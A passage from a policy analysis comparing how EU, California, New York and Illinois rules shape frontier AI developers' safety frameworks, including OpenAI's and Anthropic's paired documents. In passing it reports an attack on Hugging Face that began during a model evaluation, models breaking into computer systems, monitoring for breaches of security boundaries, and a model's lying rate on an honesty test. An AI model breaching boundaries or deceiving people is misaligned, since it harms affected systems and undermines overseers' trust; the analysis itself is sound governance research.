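A fine might take about two years, judging by one case under another EU law. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened now would end in late 2028. Companies may react much earlier, however. Christoph argues that large platforms began to take the Act more seriously once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings.

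### Whether review makes commitments more specific

The argument in favour is that a signatory that leaves out its risk tiers has broken its commitment, so vague wording puts it at risk instead of protecting it. The fault requirement also makes precise wording safer. A law that only increased the fine for breaking a framework would have neither effect.

Confidentiality should also help. The AI Office sees the whole framework, but a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary can omit details that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. A company could therefore tell the office which test it uses, what score triggers action and how its filter works, without telling rivals or groups that might sue.

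This protection is limited because the confidentiality rules bind the officials who receive the document, and an American plaintiff whose case reached discovery could still ask the company for its own copy. Confidentiality also makes the claim hard to test, because if companies became more specific in what they sent to Brussels but stayed vague in public, researchers who compared published frameworks would conclude that adequacy review had no effect. It also leaves mostly officials to notice when a company breaches a commitment, whereas customers, employees and journalists could notice too if the commitment were published.

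The office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, puts its total staff at 145, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

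If the code's drafters were right to expect between 5 and 15 providers, the current safety team has roughly three to eight people for each. That is enough to read every framework closely and object to a missing tier, but much less adequate for testing whether safeguards work, which requires rare skills and must be repeated as models change. Staff shortages may therefore lead the office to concentrate on documents, which would help make frameworks more specific but would not necessarily improve safety. An open letter from several advocacy groups and researchers, which Uuk also summarises, warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

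The preference for dialogue has mixed effects on wording. A company that talks to officials regularly can find out which phrases they dislike, which makes precise drafting less risky. But other companies learn nothing from a private conversation. Until the office publishes guidance or a decision about a framework, each company's lawyers have to guess how strict the office will be with everyone else, and a company that suspects the office is accepting vague clauses from its rivals has a reason to keep its own.

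Political pressure may also make fines less likely. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Most of the developers the AI Office supervises are American. A company that expects the Commission to avoid a confrontation will give less weight to the maximum penalty.

Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta has. This frees Meta from the commitment to write measurable tiers but not from the AI Act itself. The Commission expects more detailed information from companies outside the code, so they may have to send the AI Office the detail they would otherwise have put in a framework. xAI signed only one chapter of the code, but it is the one on safety and security, so its partial signature matters less here.

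A subtler danger is that companies will learn to write whatever the supervisor accepts. METR (2025) based its template framework mainly on the code, then warned that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A developer could copy the template's structure of tiers, triggers and procedures and produce a fairly specific document without thinking hard about its own models. Specific wording makes it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, but keeping them may do little good.

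The requirement for measurable tiers may encourage a company to choose a test that is easy to score but is a poor measure of real danger, or to set its next tier so high that no model will reach it for years. The code partly addresses the second problem by requiring the company to estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far and to give its reasons. If the estimate were "not before 2035", a reviewer would at least know to ask about the gap between that tier and the next.

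### Living wills for banks

American bank regulators have reviewed company-written plans in a similar way for more than a decade. Since the financial crisis, the largest banks have had to submit "living wills", plans that explain how they could fail without needing public money or causing wider damage. Each plan has a public section and a confidential one. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can jointly reject a plan as not credible and restrict the bank's growth or activities if it doesn't fix the problems.

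In August 2014 the regulators told 11 large banks that their plans relied on unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions, for example about how customers and trading partners would behave in a crisis. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five banks and published letters identifying the deficiencies in each. JPMorgan, for instance, had to show that it could estimate and supply the cash its main subsidiaries would need. By December, four of the five had corrected their plans. Wells Fargo had not, so the regulators barred it from setting up new foreign banking units or buying non-bank subsidiaries. Its plan passed the following April.

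The banks responded to a reviewer that could reject their plans, without being fined. But two years after general criticism in 2014, five plans were still deficient. The plans improved faster after the regulators named each bank's faults, set a deadline and made the consequences clear. The AI Office formally has comparable powers, but it has not yet published a judgment of this kind.

Bank regulators also already had examiners working inside the largest banks and could compare a plan with the bank's actual accounts. The AI Office has to ask a company for information about its models or evaluate them with a small staff. It would probably find it easier to get missing details into a document, as the bank regulators did, than to tell whether those details were true.

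### New York's oversight office

New York has created part of this system. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, and large developers will pay its running costs. The office will receive reports of safety incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of companies' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. From 2028 it will publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act.

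The Act does not let the office reject a framework or order a company to add a safeguard. Companies do not have to send the office their frameworks, though the office may consider adding that requirement. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a framework that fails to describe "in detail" how a company handles the listed subjects.

The office's power to make rules could still affect wording a good deal. It may adopt whatever rules are needed to implement the Act, so it could define "in detail". For example, a rule might require any description of a threshold to name the test, the score and the action that follows. The discretionary example clause would then be defective in New York, and the Attorney General could act on it without proving that anyone had broken a promise.

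A rule that required a particular score or safeguard would be harder to defend, because the Act only obliges companies to describe what they do. The office could therefore insist that a framework be clear, but probably not that it be good. A company that precisely stated a threshold of 95% would comply.

The department has some history of replacing general duties with precise ones. In 2017 it required the financial firms it regulates to maintain cybersecurity programmes based on their own risk assessments. In 2023 it amended those rules to add more exact requirements, including wider use of multi-factor authentication. An office in the department might do something similar with AI frameworks, though it will start with fewer companies and less settled knowledge of which precautions work.

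### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028.

The effect of audits on wording will depend on what auditors may criticise. If they only compare a company's conduct with its framework, the company can make the audit easier by promising less. The audits that California's legislators considered and dropped in 2025 would have gone slightly further, because auditors would also have had to identify passages too unclear to check. Under such a rule, an auditor could criticise the phrase "appropriate safeguards" without deciding which safeguards were appropriate. To judge whether the safeguards are good enough, auditors need much more expertise and probably an agreed set of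 standards.

Even a narrow audit could make precise promises riskier. In the earlier model, an annual audit makes a breach more likely to be discovered, which raises the expected cost of the specific clause more than that of the discretionary one. Audits of adherence would then make companies more likely to keep their existing promises but less willing to make new ones.

### OpenAI's proposal for California

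In August 2026, OpenAI suggested that California write some of the requirements itself. In a LinkedIn post, the company's global affairs team asked the state to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

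A legal minimum would largely avoid the drafting problem for the subjects it covered. If the law required a company to monitor every evaluation, the company could not weaken that duty by writing "as appropriate" into its framework, or avoid it by leaving monitoring out. The minimum would also protect careful companies from rivals that promised less. Legislators would have to draft the duty precisely, though. If the law required only "appropriate monitoring", companies could still argue about what "appropriate" meant, and a court would have to decide.

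The proposal also covers the period before a model goes on sale, when the EU's authority is most doubtful. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation, and a duty to monitor evaluations would apply even if the model never went on sale.

OpenAI had its own reasons for making the request. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and it made the request a month after disclosing the attack. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could form a "moat" around established companies, because smaller competitors would find the staff and technology harder to afford. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Legislators could reduce the burden on smaller competitors by applying the new duties only to companies above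 SB 53's existing revenue threshold.

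## How developers' wording changed as the duties took effect

OpenAI published a document meant to satisfy California's existing rules three months before it asked the state for stricter ones, and it kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate company policy. Anthropic had already divided its promises in much the same way. Each company has now written about the same dangers in two documents, one that the law requires it to follow and one that it describes as voluntary or as going beyond the law.

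### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to detail its compliance plans. The document covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control of a model, mitigations and incident response. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considered best practice, even where that differed from the law.

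Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" than the policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. Version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, required Anthropic to apply a defined set of protections before releasing any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. An outsider would have struggled to prove that a model had reached this threshold, because it was a description rather than a test score, but the consequence of reaching it was fairly clear.

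For about two months, Anthropic's firmest promises were in the document it had no legal duty to follow. It loosened those too on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety standards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi lists a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned.

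Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a company working alone could not realistically meet some of Anthropic's requirements for more capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had warned in every earlier version of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

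SB 53's adherence duty is a poor explanation for Anthropic's February change, which affected its voluntary promises rather than its compliance document. A company worried about the law's penalty would have started with the compliance document, which Anthropic had already written cautiously. The Unfair Competition Law did give the company's lawyers some reason to trim voluntary promises, but Anthropic's stated reasons are enough to explain the change.

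Version 3.0 is also more definite about disclosure than the previous version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate sections on when the company will write a "Risk Report", what the report will contain, what the company may redact, and how it will choose outside reviewers and give them access. Outsiders can check whether a report appeared much more easily than they can check whether a model crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund value these reports for their transparency but point out that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

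### OpenAI's clauses side by side

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of its European framework. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and more than three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

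Both texts are public, so a reader can compare them clause by clause.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of hacking ability | Can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out new attacks from a general goal | Almost the same words |
| Action tied to that level | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None |
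| Condition for release | OpenAI must have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model rated High | Remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels" |
| Outside testing of models | "will work with third-parties" if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, and if testing is available and feasible | "may solicit" outside input |
| Exception for rivals' conduct | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them | None |
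| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details; the legal department oversees changes to the text |
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |

OpenAI kept most of its triggers. It barely changed the definitions of its top levels for hacking and biological weapons, and it kept the statement that deciding whether a model has reached a level calls for "holistic judgment". In both documents, it mentions test scores that indicate a model may have reached a level, but it publishes none of them. It calls the hacking levels in the newer document "measurable thresholds", which the European code requires, but their definitions depend on phrases such as "reasonably hardened targets".

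The documents differ most in their responses to danger. The Preparedness Framework has a table that lists precautions beside each danger level, while the newer document's tables list examples there. The newer document also has no counterpart to the clause that called for safeguards against misalignment and caused the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. To make the same accusation under the new text, critics would have to argue that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate", a word the document uses four times in its two paragraphs on safety mitigations.

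OpenAI's legal document also leaves out what may be the company's most measurable trigger. Under the Preparedness Framework, one sign that a model has reached the Critical level in AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The legal document treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control rather than as a separate category, and it sorts models by how they compare with expert humans.

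The firm commitments in the legal document are mostly about procedure. OpenAI "will complete" an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months, and promises to publish material updates, with reasons, within 30 days. Both deadlines come from the rules it has to follow. SB 53 requires only a description of the company's approach to using outside experts, and all three sentences in the section on them use "may". OpenAI seems to have matched the precision of the legislation and the code, keeping flexibility where they allowed it.

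Much of the rest is in the present tense, such as "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations". This wording suits a law that requires developers to describe what they do. It still carries some risk, because plaintiffs can challenge a false description of current practice as misleading.

The new document is weaker in some respects but stronger in others. It covers much smaller disasters, and it covers manipulation of the public, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It also lacks the exception for rivals' conduct, though a company that decides for itself what risk is acceptable has little need for one. Linden and colleagues found a similar pattern in some privacy policies after the GDPR, which covered more subjects but said less about each.

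OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it. The European code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, so the AI Office could object if the full framework also lacks them. But the public document only summarizes the European framework, and the missing tiers and safeguards may appear in the version that officials see.

A court might not treat the two documents as fully separate. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and it sends readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how it governs releases. A prosecutor could argue that at least the appendix is part of the statutory framework. OpenAI would answer that it had named only one document as its framework under the California law, and it would have the better argument on the text. The February dispute began before OpenAI had published that document, so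 this answer would help it less in that dispute.

### What the two documents required for Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how the missing column can matter in practice. The company slowed work on Astra in August 2026 because the model might have Critical hacking capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company paused only the internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

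OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections against harmful hacking as significantly strengthened.

Read strictly, the Preparedness Framework might have required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra on 7 August. OpenAI has at least two replies. At that point it had only failed to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The framework also requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could say it had done so for the work it allowed to continue. Even so, the clause was definite enough for outsiders to ask whether OpenAI had followed it.

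They would have had much less to rely on under the legal document. Its third and highest tier for hacking has the same definition as Critical in the other text, but placing a model there triggers no specific requirement. OpenAI only has to conclude, after allowing for "appropriate safety margins", that the remaining risk is acceptable.

In the same weeks, OpenAI made some of its most precise public statements about safety in a blog post. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". The wording softens from a requirement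 to an aim to an expectation. None of this detail is in the statutory framework, which OpenAI had published in May.

OpenAI attributed these changes to faster progress in its models and to the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described them as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach. The planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is part of the same effort. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra may already have reached that level when OpenAI announced the rewrite.

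### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The later version is stricter in at least two ways. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the update, Google now tracks some dangerous abilities before they reach the "critical" levels on which the framework is built. Google has also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-government groups.

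Reaching one of the new early levels triggers a "proportionate" process of assessment and mitigation. Google has added a trigger but left itself to decide how much to do in response. OpenAI's legal document and the European code follow much the same pattern.

Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. The old framework applied to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available. It covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and promised that Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not mitigate. The new framework adds loss of control as a third risk area. Meta calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), but a framework can cover more risks without making stronger commitments about any of them.

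xAI became more specific before any law required it to. Gallagher reports that its first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. In August 2025 it replaced the draft with a framework that included the 50% limit on lying in the MASK honesty test. After the argument over its coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A company that can see a numerical limit can aim just under it, which is one reason a precise threshold may say less about safety than it seems to.

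The company's next framework is dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI (2025) states that the framework complies with the California law and "outlines xAI's approach to policies for handling significant risks". Describing an approach to policies is weaker than making a promise, though the wording is close to the statute's own. xAI (2026) used similar wording in the version that took effect on 30 June, and cautioned that it is difficult to anticipate everything the public might do with its models.

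xAI names the California statute in its opening paragraphs. Google DeepMind and Meta begin theirs by describing severe risks and their general approach to them, so a reader can't tell from those passages whether the companies regard the documents as their frameworks under SB 53.

| Developer | Trigger before SB 53 | Firmest consequence before SB 53 | Changes by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Described abilities | Apply defined protections or hold the model back | Separate legal document without binding mitigations; no commitment to pause in the voluntary policy; more detail on public reporting |
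| OpenAI | Described abilities | Halt development at the Critical level | Separate legal document with similar triggers and no halt; the halt stays in the older policy |
| Google DeepMind | Described abilities | Review mitigations before release | Earlier triggers and a higher security standard |
| Meta | Described catastrophic scenarios that a model would make possible | Stop development at the critical level | Loss of control added |
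| xAI | Test scores, including 50% on MASK | Do not deploy above the limit | New framework that names SB 53, revised in June |

All five pre-law texts left the final decision to people inside the company. In theirs, Anthropic and OpenAI each said they might lower their safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. In February 2025 Google had written that its adoption of some measures could depend on whether other developers did the same.

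The period since EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026 is too short for a similar comparison. Anthropic and xAI both revised their documents in the five weeks before that date, but Anthropic's revision looks more like routine maintenance than preparation for enforcement. The July text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was already version 3.4, less than five months after version 3.0, and has the same main headings.

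### Studies that score frameworks

Researchers who graded the frameworks companies wrote before the penalties did not find them clear, which counts against the idea that penalties made frameworks vague. In 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave low scores throughout, using criteria grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still have scored only about half the available marks. Hardly any companies stated numerically how much risk they would tolerate, or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

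Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined a single policy in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. Using a design researchers' theory of how strongly an object pushes people towards an action, they asked whether each part of the policy demands, requests, encourages or allows an action. They concluded that the policy requests evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and allows OpenAI's chief executive to release models with very dangerous capabilities.

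That reading is harsh for a document that contains the promise to halt, but it follows from asking what the text guarantees, since the company's leaders make the final decisions and can rewrite the policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reached a similar view in April 2025. Its author liked the new structure but thought the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards contain little about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

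METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies without grading them, using Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's April 2025 text and xAI's August 2025 framework, among others. METR looks for conditions for halting a release and for halting development, among other elements. In its legal document, OpenAI kept the conditions for halting a release in general terms. On halting development, it says only that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", which implies that other models might not be.

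These studies describe the starting point and can't measure the effect of the law. A more direct test would be to have graders score OpenAI's two documents, or Anthropic's, against the same criteria, with the names and legal references removed. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a suitable method in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), with seven criteria and grades from A to F. A lower score for the legal document would show that the company had promised less in it, but not why.

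### Legal and other causes

The evidence that the law caused companies to loosen their wording is mixed. A legal cause would be most convincing if companies had loosened only the binding text, around the dates when duties began, and their lawyers had explained the changes. Loosening that started before the law, or that happened only in voluntary documents, would weaken the case most.

The timing shows that the law caused companies to write new documents. Anthropic and xAI finished theirs within two weeks of SB 53 taking effect, and OpenAI's cites the legal requirements it is meant to satisfy. These documents are additions, and there is no earlier, firmer version of OpenAI's or Anthropic's compliance text to compare them with, so they are not evidence that the law made anyone's promises vaguer.

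The contrast between each company's two documents is better evidence. Competition might lead OpenAI to give up its promise to halt, but it doesn't explain why the company would keep the promise in one document and omit it from the other. Immature tests don't explain this either. They may well explain why OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but OpenAI trusted its definition for hacking enough to use it in both documents, and already had a consequence to go with it. The omission probably had something to do with the document's legal function.

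That could still mean either that OpenAI's lawyers feared a penalty for breaking the promise or that the staff who wrote the document simply described the company's approach, as the statute requires. The earlier calculations suggest that the penalty would hardly influence a company of OpenAI's size if a breach counts as a single violation, but its lawyers might take it more seriously if a court could count each day as a separate violation.

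OpenAI has not said which motive applied. Its legal department oversees changes to the document and decides which updates it needs, so lawyers clearly influence the wording, but they would normally do so for a compliance document whatever the penalty. A company also has little to gain from announcing that it removed a promise because it feared being sued, so OpenAI's silence isn't strong evidence against a legal motive.

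Companies were already loosening their promises before the adherence duty existed. In April 2025 OpenAI added the exception for rivals' conduct in an update that *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents as a sharper focus on the most important risks. The following month Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

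Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard policies of this kind "once they become inconvenient". They gave a commercial reason rather than a legal one, arguing that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause fits that prediction better than an explanation based on penalties. It also fits a change of strategy, because Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were the wrong tool and ambitious goals work better.

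Faster progress in AI can lead developers to weaken their commitments or make them more exact. Anthropic found that it could not deliver some of the safeguards it had promised for future models, and promised less. OpenAI found that a model might have reached its highest danger level for hacking, and published more exact rules for monitoring. Google DeepMind and Meta extended their frameworks after SB 53 took effect. These changes fit the claim that companies are most cautious in the text they have labelled as legally binding better than the broader claim that legal risk makes every safety document vaguer.

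Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Developers read each other's policies, so even a change with no legal cause could spread through the industry and be hard to distinguish from a common reaction to the law. Williams and Freund also think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. On that view, some loosening makes a framework more accurate.

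New York's law requires more detail than California's but sets the same maximum penalty for a first violation, so it may soon provide clearer evidence of why OpenAI and Anthropic left safeguards for each tier out of their legal documents. If the companies respond by adding those safeguards, the main reason for the omission would appear to be that California's law requires so little. If they add only longer accounts of committees and procedures, fear of being held to a promise would be the more likely explanation.
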